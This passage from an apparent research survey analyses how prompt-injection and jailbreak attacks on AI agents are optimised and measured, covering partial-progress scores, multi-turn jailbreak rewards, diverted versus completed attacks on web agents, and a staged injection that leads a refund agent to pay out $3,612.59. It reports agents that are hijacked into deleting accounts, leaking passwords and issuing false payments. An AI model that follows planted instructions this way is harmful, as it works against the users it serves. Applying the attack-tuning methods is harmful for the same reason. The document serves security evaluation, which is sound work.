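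The test used a reduced set of tasks, and the two targets were much closer in the share of task pairs with at least one success, which was about 35 percent for the stated intention and about 30 percent for the exact call. In a set of 20 pairs, that would be a difference of one pair. Targeting the stated intention therefore seems to have improved reliability on already vulnerable tasks more than it made new tasks vulnerable.

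This result doesn't necessarily contradict the case against agreeing phrases as targets for agents, because the phrases in this test named the specific action, while GCG's original target was a general expression of agreement. The alternative was also particularly difficult, and the comparison didn't include a moving target like UDora's.

### Short-sighted and planning attackers

Researchers who attacked game-playing programs and simulated robots faced a similar choice years earlier. Their attacks slightly distort what an agent observes, such as the image of a game screen, so that it makes a worse move. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tried two such attacks on five Atari games.

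One attack distorted frames only when the agent strongly preferred one move, such as when the ball in Pong was close to the paddle, and pushed the agent towards the move it ranked lowest. Distorting about a quarter of the frames reduced the agent's score as much as distorting all of them. The attack never calculated the long-term effect of a move, but the strength of the agent's preference was a good enough guide to when a mistake would be harmful.

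The other attacker used a model that predicts future frames to plan a series of moves leading to a chosen situation, then distorted the screen to induce the first move. After the agent moved, the attacker planned again from the resulting position. In three of the five games, it brought the agent to the chosen situation more than 70 percent of the time, from up to 40 steps away. It did worse in the two games with random enemies, where its predictions were less accurate.

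Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the optimal attacker as the one that minimizes the agent's total reward over the whole run. They also proved a limit on the damage:

largest loss of reward ≤ α · largest change in action probabilities

where α is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and on how much the agent values future ones. The limit works in one direction only. An attacker who can barely change the agent's actions can't do much damage, but one who changes them a great deal may still do little. The same is true of an injection's early action when there is no other route to harm.

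The limit is also very loose. If each future step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward available in one step. No attacker could reduce the agent's total discounted reward by more than 200 times the one-step maximum, so the limit is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1 percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues then compared a short-sighted attacker, which changed the agent's next action as much as possible, with one guided by an estimate of long-term reward. A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), added an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to minimize reward over the whole run. The table gives the simulated robots' average rewards. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

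| Robot and year of study | No attack | Largest change in next action | Guided by long-term estimate | Trained on whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 2020 | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 | not tested |
| Humanoid, 2020 | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 | not tested |
| Ant, 2021 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 2021 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The short-sighted attacker did hardly any damage on Walker2d, about as much as random noise, but on Humanoid it was nearly as good as the attacker that looked further ahead. In the 2021 tests, the attacker trained on whole runs made robots move in the opposite direction, so their rewards are negative. Part of that attacker's lead may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several settings for the two far-sighted attackers and reported the best result for each.

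These results support the warning in the example of A and B that the text that most changes the agent's next action may not do the most harm. But Lin and colleagues' planning attacker has no counterpart in the bookkeeping case, where the attacker acts only once.

In principle, training on whole runs could also work against the bookkeeping agent. The 2021 attacker didn't need access to the agent's weights, because it treated the agent as part of the environment and learned by running it many times. An attacker with a good copy of the bookkeeping agent could do the same. But a simulated robot gets a reward or penalty at every step, and each step takes very little compute, while the bookkeeping attacker gets only a single yes or no at the end of a run that takes much more. Targeting the early action lets the attacker avoid training on whole runs, even though that method did best on robots.

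## Scores for partial progress

Counting first deviating actions still gives only a yes or no for each run, so a search gets no guidance until some version of the supplier's document causes a deviation. A dense score also ranks the failed runs. It might give 2 out of 10 to a run in which the agent ignored the added passage, and 6 to one in which the agent considered the new account but decided not to use it.

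The search can then build on the second text, but this helps only if higher-scoring texts lead to theft more often. Researchers seldom test that directly. They also score texts in quite different ways: by another model's rating of the agent's response or of the planted text, by success against an easier target, or by how far a failed run got.

### A rating of the first response

In their version of TAP, Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge the agent's first response, rating from 1 to 10 how far the agent seemed to intend to follow the attacker's goal. They then compared the judge's predictions with AgentDojo's checks of what the agent had done. This comparison is the best direct test of such a score so far.

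| Target | Real successes that the judge predicted | Predicted successes that were real | All predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 29.4% | 85.9% |

The judge's predictions of success were right less often on GPT-5, but they were much more informative there. Since the judge missed no successes, all its errors were false alarms, and we can work out how often it predicted success:

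share of runs predicted to succeed = (1 − share of correct predictions) / (1 − share of predicted successes that were real)

This gives 98 percent for Qwen3-4B and 20 percent for GPT-5. About 51 percent of the attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded, so a prediction of success raised the probability only to 52 percent. On GPT-5, about 6 percent succeeded, and a prediction of success raised the probability to 29 percent.

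The judge correctly dismissed about 85 percent of the failed attacks on GPT-5 but less than 4 percent of those on Qwen3-4B. Its higher accuracy on GPT-5 therefore can't be due only to the fact that most attacks on GPT-5 fail, which is the main explanation Hofer and colleagues give.

The test may make the judge look worse than it is. It reduces the rating to a yes or no, while the search uses the whole scale, and texts rated 9 may succeed more often than texts rated 7. The success rates of 51 and 6 percent are also close to those of finished attacks, so the judge had probably helped to select the texts in the test, which would leave few low-rated ones. For the same reason, the 100 percent figures don't prove that the judge never discards a good text early in a search.

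Hofer and colleagues average the ratings over repeated trials. This evens out differences between the agent's responses, but if the judge consistently scores a polite acknowledgement as a commitment, the average will be wrong in the same way. In the bookkeeping case, the first response comes at step 3, so the rating can't reflect what the agent does when it sees the old payments at step 5.

### A comparison with the best text so far

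AutoInject, the attack generator from Chen and colleagues, gets an extra reward from a feedback model, GPT-4o-mini. The model receives the attacker's goal, the user's task, the new text and the best text so far. Its score is the probability it assigns to the new text being more effective than the previous best, so texts that both fail can still get different scores.

The feedback model judges a text's effectiveness without access to the agent's run, so a high score is no evidence that the agent came closer to the harmful action. The score is also relative to the current best text, so scores from different stages of a search aren't comparable. A text that scores 0.6 against a strong text may be more effective than one that scores 0.9 against a weak text.

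The comparison is only one part of the reward:

reward = α · (the harm happened) + β · (the agent completed the user's task) + γ · (comparison score)

The final outcome therefore still counts. The second term is optional, because many attackers can't observe it, and γ changes during training so that the comparison matters most early on. On AgentDojo, AutoInject did better than every handwritten attack that Chen and colleagues tried:

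| Target | AutoInject | Best handwritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 12.6% | 5.7% |

The Claude figures cover 144 test cases. Chen and colleagues accessed the model through a service that added its own filter.

These rates probably measure how often the search found a text that worked once, rather than how reliably the texts work. Claude completed the user's task in 98.5 percent of cases under attack, compared with 75 percent without an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward for completing the task. But an attack seems unlikely to make an agent better at its task, and keeping the best of up to 260 tries would also raise the completion rate.

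Chen and colleagues also reran the banking tasks without the comparison score. Success fell from 36.6 to 25.0 percent on GPT-5 nano and from 97.7 to 95.1 percent on GPT-4.1 nano. The larger drop on GPT-5 nano is expected, since a dense score should matter more where success is rarer. But the evidence is thin. If each version ran once on the 144 cases, the margin of error on that drop would be about 11 points, almost as large as the drop. Banking is also easy for the attacker, with a success rate on GPT-5 nano three times the rate across all of AgentDojo, so the test leaves out the harder settings where a dense score should help most.

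The score helped little without training. With the attacking model's weights frozen, adding the comparison raised success on GPT-5 nano from only 17.4 to 19.4 percent. A search that made random edits and used the same reward did worse than AutoInject on every target.

It isn't clear that comparing texts works better than rating responses. Chen and colleagues report 42.5 percent for AutoInject on Qwen3-4B and 36.6 percent for TAP, but that version of TAP used GPT-5-mini to write the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead, TAP reached 44.6 percent.

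### Success against an easier model

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an injection partial credit for succeeding on a model other than the target. Its attacker, RL-Hammer, tries each injection on the target and on Llama 3.1 8B, which is easier to attack. An injection earns the full reward if it works on both models and part of it if it works on only one. When the attacker was rewarded only for success on the target, its success rate against well-defended models stayed near zero even after long training.

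An attacker trained on Llama alone succeeded 100 percent of the time on Llama and never on GPT-4o. Training on both models raised its success rate on GPT-4o to 98 percent. Success on Llama, the easier model, was therefore useful as part of the reward, even though it did not predict success on GPT-4o.

Wen and colleagues noticed that midway through training on an easy model, the attacker occasionally found texts that also worked on a harder one. With more training, it specialized in the easy model's weaknesses. The score became a worse measure of progress toward the real goal as the attacker got better at raising it. The joint reward counters this by scoring texts higher when they work on both models.

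Training an attacker against an easier model works better if that model shares the target's weaknesses. An attacker trained against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a model built to resist injections, succeeded 99 percent of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version. It succeeded 11 percent of the time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-5.

This kind of score could in principle measure delayed harm directly, because the attacker can run the easier agent all the way to the payment. But a weak bookkeeping agent might never compare the new account with earlier payments. A document could then score well without helping to get past the check at step 5, where the real agent is most likely to stop. Wen and colleagues tested only whether the model took one intended action, so their results don't show how serious this problem would be.

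### A diagnosis of the failed run

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to diagnose each run from the agent's visible actions and replies. The rules label the attack as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored, and add a short description of what happened. Another model then uses the diagnosis to revise the text.

The labels are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so a detected attack counts as closer to success than an ignored one. That ranking is doubtful in the bookkeeping case. An attack scores one point if the agent warns the staff about a false account number and zero if the agent pays the usual account without comment, even though the warning may end the scheme.

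IterInject also averages these points over attempts to decide which disguise to try first on the next target. If the agent ignores a disguise once and then falls for it, that disguise averages 1.5. A disguise that only ever achieves partial success averages 2, so the search ranks it higher even though it has never fully worked.

Tests on InjecAgent's two-step data thefts show how much partial and complete success can differ. The researchers compared IterInject with AgentVigil, an older search method that makes generic changes without diagnosing failures.

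| Target | Method | Gathered the data | Also sent it | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | IterInject | 75.0% | 44.5% | 59% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | AgentVigil | 70.3% | 60.2% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | IterInject | 100% | 89.8% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentVigil | 98.4% | 93.8% | 95% |
| GLM-5.1 | IterInject | 25.0% | 22.7% | 91% |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentVigil | 31.3% | 21.9% | 70% |
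| Qwen3.5-27B | IterInject | 62.5% | 60.2% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | AgentVigil | 59.4% | 58.6% | 99% |

On three of the four models, the method that did better at the first step did worse at the complete theft. The only large gap is in complete thefts on MiniMax, a difference of 20 out of 128 cases, but the MiniMax result shows that different completion rates can reverse a ranking.

A fuller record of past failures seems to help. On Qwen3.5-27B, showing the revising model every earlier attempt and its diagnosis raised the rate of complete thefts from 34.4 to 60.2 percent, while the success rate of attacks that needed only one harmful action rose from 66.7 to 69.2 percent. *IterInject* suggests that the model could track which parts of a theft had already worked. But most of the improvement came at the first step, where the rate rose from 39.8 to 62.5 percent.

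The researchers also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a MiniMax model. They achieved five of nine goals. The three goals that required lasting changes to files reached only partial success. They count partial success as progress, but a search can stay there indefinitely.

Another of their experiments tested whether partly successful texts are close to succeeding. They artificially increased attention to the planted text in Qwen3.5-27B's middle and later layers. At the strongest setting, the agent's behaviour changed in 12 of 30 partly successful cases and 15 of 32 failed ones, so partial success did not make a change more likely. But the model was less certain about its output in the partly successful cases, as one would expect if they were close to succeeding. With so few cases and such a crude intervention, the question remains open.

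In *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, the attacker plants several texts and uses the record of a run to decide which one to change. The early texts are meant to lead the agent to an intermediate action, such as a search, and the later ones are meant to turn that action into the harm. If the agent never takes the intermediate action, the attacker rewrites the text meant to cause it. If the agent takes that action but not the harmful one, the attacker rewrites the later text. This requires access to the agent's tool calls and reasoning.

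The rule assumes that a failure is caused by the text at the stage where it appears. But an insistent first text may get the agent to take the intermediate action and also make it suspicious, so that it refuses at a later stage. The attacker will then keep rewriting the later text when the problem is in the first.

These attacks succeeded 21.5 percent of the time on GPT-5.1, compared with 2.1 percent for a single handwritten message. Neither succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the single message was also fixed, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of having several texts. Jiang and colleagues found that allowing more turns helped much more than allowing more rounds of revision, but an attacker who sends one doctored bill can't add turns.

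### An attacker who speaks at every turn

An attacker in a conversation can use partial scores in a way that the sender of a bill can't. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to jailbreak chatbots over several turns. The main reward is the harmfulness of the chatbot's final reply, and two process rewards score the individual turns. One measures how harmful the turn's reply is and gives nothing for a refusal. The other measures how close the reply's meaning is to the forbidden request, and gives more weight to later turns.

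Against Gemma 2 9B, training on the final reply alone gave a 65.4 percent success rate, and adding both process rewards raised it to 77.8 percent. The average across four chatbots rose from 81.4 to 86.2 percent. These rates count a request as a success if at least one of three attempts works.

Xiong and colleagues first checked their scores against real conversations. In successful jailbreaks, the harmfulness of the replies jumped only at the last turn, so by itself it gave little information about the earlier messages. Closeness in meaning rose steadily. They also inserted messages of varying harmfulness into existing conversations. Moderately harmful messages made the final reply more harmful, but very harmful ones provoked refusals and left the attacker worse off than inserting nothing. A score that always rewarded a more harmful early message would therefore mislead the attacker.

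Credit assignment over time is a problem for this attacker, and process rewards, which score each turn, help with it. Each message gets credit for the scores of its own turn and the turns after it, so the attacker can learn that a particular message, such as the third, was the mistake. It can also change its approach after a bad reply.

Someone with a copy of the bookkeeping agent could score its behaviour at steps 3, 4 and 5 in the same way. But those scores would all apply to one document, and choosing between documents would require combining them into one number. The separate scores might still show where the run went wrong.

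### Whether the final outcome corrects the score

A common objection to dense scores is that optimization can exploit their errors. The more texts a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that the judge overrates. Wen and colleagues saw similar exploitation with two additions to their reward. A bonus for putting the attack in the correct format led the attacker to perfect the format and neglect the attack, even when the bonus was small. Rewards for variety led it to change capital letters and add irrelevant sentences. Neither addition was meant to measure progress towards the harm, but a search can exploit a flawed measure of progress in the same way.

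The usual reply is to keep the final outcome in the reward, as AutoInject and RL-Hammer both do. A text that merely impresses the feedback model then earns less than one that also works. Whether this is enough depends on how common success is. Let s be a text's average dense score and λ the weight of that score relative to the outcome. The combined reward prefers text A to a more harmful text B whenever

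λ · (s_A − s_B) > P(H | B) − P(H | A)

Suppose λ is 0.2 and texts A and B score 0.9 and 0.4, so the left side of the inequality is 0.1. If A causes theft in 20 percent of runs and B in 50 percent, the theft rates differ by 0.3, which is more than 0.1, and the search correctly ranks B higher. If the rates are 1 and 5 percent, they differ by only 0.04, and the search ranks A higher even though B causes theft five times as often. More runs won't correct this, because the inequality already uses the true averages.

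A smaller λ would help here, but it gives less protection in training than one might expect. GRPO, which AutoInject and RL-Hammer both use, divides each attempt's distance from its group's average by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, and the attempts do equally well on the user's task, only the dense score varies:

(γ · s_i − average of γ · s) / (standard deviation of γ · s) = (s_i − average of s) / (standard deviation of s)

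The weight γ cancels, so the dense score alone determines what the attacking model learns from that group, however small γ is. Most groups are like this when success is rare. This probably explains why even a small format bonus could dominate training in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

An attacker can use final outcomes to correct the score only once the search succeeds fairly often. Until then, when the attacker most needs a dense score, the search depends entirely on how good that score is.

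Hofer and colleagues, like AutoInject and RL-Hammer, count an attack as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action, so a bad score wastes attempts and makes the agent look safer than it is. A tester overstates the risk by reporting partial successes or high ratings as if they were harm. To check the score, a tester can run some high-scoring and some mid-scoring texts to the end. If both groups cause harm equally often, the score wasn't helping the search, and a low success rate is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

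## Hijacked agents that do not complete the attacker's goal

Partial successes can far outnumber completed attacks. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *WASP*, a benchmark from Meta, that web agents began following planted instructions in 16 to 86 percent of cases but completed the attacker's goal in 0 to 17 percent. A later paper, *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), cites the first range as WASP's "attack success rates". Reading that range as the rate of harm would overstate the harm about tenfold.

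### Two measures of success

WASP runs agents on isolated copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker has an ordinary account, so they can post an issue or a comment but can't change the page layout or other people's posts. WASP includes 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account. The researchers wrote the injections by hand and combined each goal with two simple user tasks and two forms of injection, which gave 84 cases per agent.

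For the first measure, GPT-4o read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. For the second, code checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal by the end. Dividing the second number by the first gives only an approximate completion rate, because a confused agent can count as diverted without doing anything for the attacker.

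| Agent | Diverted (of 84) | Goal completed (of 84) | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4o, page text only | 27 | 1 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 3 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| o1, tool calling, system message | 72 | 14 | 19% |
| o1, tool calling, developer message | 49 | 13 | 27% |

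Evtimov and colleagues also tested five versions with an added warning about injections. Across all 13 versions, the attacks diverted the agent 498 times, and the agent completed the attacker's goal 49 times. The lowest rate of diversion and the highest rate of completion were both 14 in 84, or 16.7 percent, which the preprint gives as 16 percent in some places and 17 in others. Evtimov and colleagues kept the figure of 86 percent in the abstract of the final paper, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, but dropped the other three.

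The two o1 versions differ only in which message describes the agent's tools. Moving that description from the system message to the developer message cut diversions by a third but prevented only one completed attack. A tester who counted only diversions would greatly overestimate how much the change protected the agent.

Completion rates also depend on how the judge defines partial success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two judges to score the same 14,560 runs. They counted similar numbers of full successes, 819 and 772, but the first counted 298 partial successes and the second 1,060. The completion rate, meaning full successes as a share of full and partial successes combined, is therefore 73 percent by the first judge and 42 percent by the second. Small differences in this rate between studies therefore mean little.

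### Lack of skill and lost instructions

Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for all 21 goals. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, but often it kept trying to carry out the attacker's goal and did something irrelevant, such as clicking the wrong part of the page. The agents also failed most multi-step tasks on the same two sites when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 14 to 19 percent, o1 21 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 2 percent.

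Longer goals seem to be harder to complete. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine simulated websites. On two of the sites, about 90 percent or more of the attacker's goals take at least ten actions. Agents clicked the attacker's planted links and buttons about as often on those two sites as on the others, but the two sites had the lowest average attack success rates, at about 13 percent. The agents may have lacked the skill to finish longer goals, but a longer goal also gives an agent more chances to abandon it.

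An agent can also lose the attacker's instruction. The software behind the first three agents in the table shows the model only the current page, its address and the user's request. If a plain-text injection sends the agent to another page, the model can no longer see the instruction. For GPT-4o-mini and for GPT-4o with screenshots, plain-text injections caused 22 diversions and no completed attacks. Injections in the form of a link that carried the instruction to the next page caused 43 diversions and five completed attacks. Five is a small number, but the software's lack of memory would produce this pattern.

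The result was reversed for the two Claude models and o1, which keep some history. The links diverted these three agents (counting o1 with the system message) in 111 of 126 cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 6. The plain-text injections diverted them in 55 cases and achieved the goal in 16. A search that counted diversions would therefore have chosen the links, the less harmful form of attack. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which works from screenshots, may not see all of a long address. That can't explain the result for o1, which reads the page as text.

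### Agents that turn back

Some agents abandon the attacker's goal even though they have the skill to complete it and still have the instruction. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches a web agent do an ordinary task, finds places where an outsider could add text, and revises its attacks after each failure. The researchers ran it five times for each attacker goal, and each row of the table covers three goals, or 15 runs. "Adopted" means the agent took up the attacker's goal, whether or not it finished.

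| Model and agent software | Site | Goal adopted | Goal completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, BrowserUse | Forum | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, BrowserUse | Forum | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| GPT-4o, BrowserUse | Forum | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, BrowserUse | Code repository | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, Agent-E | Code repository | 9 | 7 | 78% |

GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through, especially before an irreversible action. When the attacker's goal was to delete the user's forum account, GPT-4o adopted the goal in all five runs but completed it only once, while GPT-4.1 completed it in all four runs in which it adopted the goal. GPT-4o was able to operate the forum, since it gave away the user's password in all four runs in which it adopted that goal, after the attack had presented this as a verification step.

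The last two rows use the same model in different software. BrowserUse uses one model to reason and act, so it can detect partway through that something is wrong. Agent-E has a planner that passes each step to a separate browser component and gets back only a success or failure result. If an injection takes over the browser component, the planner can't detect it. The counts are small, and some BrowserUse failures probably reflect a lack of skill. One goal required a long form, which the agent never completed.

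An agent may even cause the harm and then undo it. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its effect is still there when the run ends, and they check separately for effects that appeared and then disappeared. Counting only lasting effects makes sense for a changed account setting, but an agent can't take back a password it has sent to a stranger.

### Agents that ask first

Hofer and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5 commonly failed because the model responded with a request for more details, even when the injection prohibited questions. This stops the attack in a test where nobody answers. But in the bookkeeping case, a busy employee might confirm the new account number, and the agent would then pay the attacker.

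*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that shows agents outside text as images, and the same behaviour interfered with the test. With its default prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack in the AgentDojo trials, but the transcripts showed that it often put off payments with incomplete details. The researchers therefore added a system prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

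With this autonomy prompt and no image defence, at least one of seven fixed attack texts worked on 1.5 percent of the task pairs. A much larger pool of attacks, from automated searches and human experts, succeeded on 97.6 percent of the banking pairs. The difference comes mainly from the stronger attacks. We don't know how well the same pool would have done under the default prompt, so we can't tell how much protection the questions gave. But a company that wants its agent to work unattended has a reason to write a similar prompt, and would lose whatever protection there was.

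### "Security by incompetence"

Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to attacks was the agents' limited ability rather than weak injections. They called this "security through incompetence" in the preprint and "security by incompetence" in the final version. If they are right, better agents will complete more attacks.

Whether they do depends on two things that can change in opposite directions:

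completion rate = P(agent keeps pursuing the goal) · P(agent succeeds, if it keeps pursuing)

Suppose a hijacked older agent keeps pursuing the attacker's goal 90 percent of the time but succeeds in only 20 percent of those attempts, while a newer one keeps pursuing it 20 percent of the time and succeeds in 90 percent of those attempts. Both complete the goal 18 percent of the time. More skill would make the older agent much more dangerous but would hardly affect the newer one.

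The best evidence for the prediction comes from WASP, where GPT-4o-mini and o1 faced the same injections through the same kind of tool-calling software. GPT-4o-mini completed none of the 45 attacks that diverted it, while o1, a much more capable model, completed 14 of 72 in one version and 13 of 49 in the other.

In MUZZLE's best-known result, its injections succeeded in 86.7 percent of 30 runs, compared with 20 percent for WASP's fixed wording. Syros and colleagues chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so 86.7 percent is not its success rate on goals in general. WASP's wording may also have done worse because of its position on the page. On the forum, where it never succeeded, new posts quickly moved out of view.

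GPT-4o gives a fairer comparison because both studies tested it. Its completion rate in WASP was 4 to 8 percent without the added warning. In MUZZLE's main tests, it adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18 of those, or 42 percent. The model was the same, so the higher rate must have come from something else, possibly better attacks, better agent software, easier goals or the several attempts that each MUZZLE run could include.

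Zhang, Baroian and colleagues isolated the effect of the agent by trying their whole pool of attacks on six models. Without the image defence, the pool succeeded on 97.6 percent of banking pairs with Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 14.3 percent with the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. The rates were 83.3 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.0 percent for GPT-5.5. These results are the opposite of what "security by incompetence" predicts. The differences are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the automated searches had targeted the two smaller models but not the larger ones, and only Haiku had the autonomy prompt.

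An agent's skill matters less in AgentDojo than in WASP, because the agent calls tools directly and doesn't have to navigate a website. Agents that tried to do the harm usually managed it. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, in tests with fixed attack texts, also counted attempts with wrong or incomplete details as successes, the success rate rose by at most 5.4 percentage points on any of ten models.

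### Newer web agents

When attacks on web agents from 2026 fail, it is also more often because the agent resists than because it cannot complete the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first tried fixed injections, then allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the text in response to the agent. Success rose from 2 to 31 percent on Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.5 to 65 percent on GPT-5.5. The agents were the same, so the increase came from the revisions and the extra attempts.

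Most of those successes only changed the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in an application, the revised attacks succeeded 8 percent of the time on Sonnet 5, 29 percent on GPT-5.5, and 59 percent on the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be worse than Haiku at operating an application, so resistance more plausibly explains its lower rate.

ANGLER includes still newer models. Its web-page attacks begin with a link or button, and a second planted text on the next page is meant to make the agent complete the attacker's goal. With pop-ups, GPT-4o clicked in 83 percent of runs and completed the goal in 42 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked in 76 percent and completed it in 14 percent. For any of the four kinds of web-page attack, GPT-6.1 Sol clicked in at most 5.4 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3 percent.

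GPT-6.1 Sol can carry out an attacker's goal when it accepts it. When Huang and colleagues added the attacker's instruction to the user's own request, the agent completed the goal 32.5 percent of the time. Its low success rates on web-page attacks therefore come mostly from not starting on the attacker's goal. On Sonnet 5.5, instructions hidden in ordinary page content succeeded in 2.2 percent of runs, even though the agent never clicked the planted link. That may be only one or two runs, but it means a low click rate doesn't rule out harm by another route.

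ANGLER's search seemed to improve completion without affecting clicks, but much of that improvement may be luck. On Qwen3-VL, removing any one of its three adaptive parts lowered attack success from 14.6 percent to between 10.3 and 12.0 percent, while the click rate stayed between 39 and 41 percent. However, the full method's success also varied across three runs, which scored 14.6, 12.1 and 11.0 percent.

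Vulnerability can rise and then fall across models in the same family. *INFUSE* reports that attacks compromised GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent of runs, GPT-5 in 26.3 percent and the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent. GPT-5 may have had the skill to follow more injections than Nano, and later training may have taught GPT-5.4 to refuse more of them.

A weak agent's incompetence would not protect the bookkeeping company, because paying the bill is part of the agent's ordinary work. The attackers in WASP want something extra, such as a deleted project, and the agent has to work out how to do it.

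### Why a defender may count diversions anyway

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count every diversion in WASP as a successful attack, "erring on the side of caution". They tested PRUDENTIA, an agent that hides untrusted text from the model that plans its actions. If the planner needs to read such text, the agent must either have the user vouch for it first or get approval for any consequential action that follows. By this count, attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never against PRUDENTIA.

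Defenders have good reasons to count hijacked agents even when they do not complete the attacker's goal. A low completion rate can rise when the company changes its model, software or prompt, as GPT-4o's results in BrowserUse and Agent-E suggest. Diverting an agent also harms the user, even if the attacker gains nothing. In ANGLER, the adaptive attacks reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed from 61.9 to 44.4 percent.

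A company would not want to keep an agent incompetent to make it safer. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) studied a related threat, in which attacks on web software pass through coding agents. The few differences in attack success between three agents arose because agents failed to carry out a request properly, and similar failures also disrupted legitimate tasks.

The cautious count doesn't change PRUDENTIA's score, because an agent that is never diverted can't complete an attack. But it makes the ordinary agent look worse, so the table in that study overstates how much harm PRUDENTIA prevented. WASP's user tasks also suit this defence. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post WASP's standard comment on an issue without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. The researchers made the correct comment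 depend on the description, so the agent had to read it. PRUDENTIA would then have to expose the planner to the text or ask the user for help.

Counting diversions is therefore reasonable for a company deciding whether an agent can safely read strangers' text unattended. To estimate losses or choose between two defences, the company also needs to count completed attacks. Otherwise, it could pay for a change like the one to o1's messages, which prevented 23 diversions but only one completed attack.

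## Harm that appears late or in a later session

The web agents tested in WASP seldom completed the attacker's goal, so counting how often attacks diverted them overstated the harm. Measuring early can also understate harm, because a test that stops too soon records a delayed attack as a failure. An agent may read planted text, do nothing suspicious for several steps, and then cause harm while finishing the user's task or in another session a week later.

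### A third refund

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a shop's refunds against its orders, payments and returns. In a normal run, the agent issues two refunds that are due and notes that the customer on another order has already been refunded. In the attacked run, the tool's reply to the first refund contains an added record, which falsely states that the payment processor returned the earlier refund on that other order, so the customer never received it. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against the shop's genuine records, and all three match. It then issues a third refund, of $3,612.59, on that order and lists it in its final report as a problem it has fixed.

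The refund comes three material steps (steps that advance the attack) after the false record enters the conversation. Until then, the agent is looking things up, so a judge that rated only its first response would probably see an agent checking its facts. A check on the user's task would find both legitimate refunds and a complete report. The shop's records do show the order as refunded, but the false record has already given the agent a reason to disregard this. The agent's checks confirm everything except that reason, which the attack depends on.

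Liu and colleagues call this a staged injection. The attacker tailors the text to a particular workflow, the harm takes at least two causally connected steps, and the user's main task continues. The attacker can't change the text once the run starts.

To find such attacks, the researchers first recorded 320 normal runs each of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on eight kinds of office and programming work. A language model then read a complete normal run and designed an attack for that task, choosing the goal and where to plant the text. The agent repeated the task from the same starting point, with the planted text as the only deliberate change. Another model judged from the record whether the attacker's goal had been achieved and whether the planted text was responsible. After a failure, a diagnosis of what went wrong informed the next attempt.

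This search needed very few runs, although it scored complete runs, which takes more computation than the alternatives. Each combination of task, goal and place for the text got at most three attempts, and each of the 640 normal runs led to at least one successful attack. GCG tried about 200,000 candidates per search. The search probably needed so few attempts because the designing model had information about how the task normally went and could put a false claim where the agent would rely on it. The search could also move on to another goal when one proved difficult, which an attacker who wants money in one particular account can't do.

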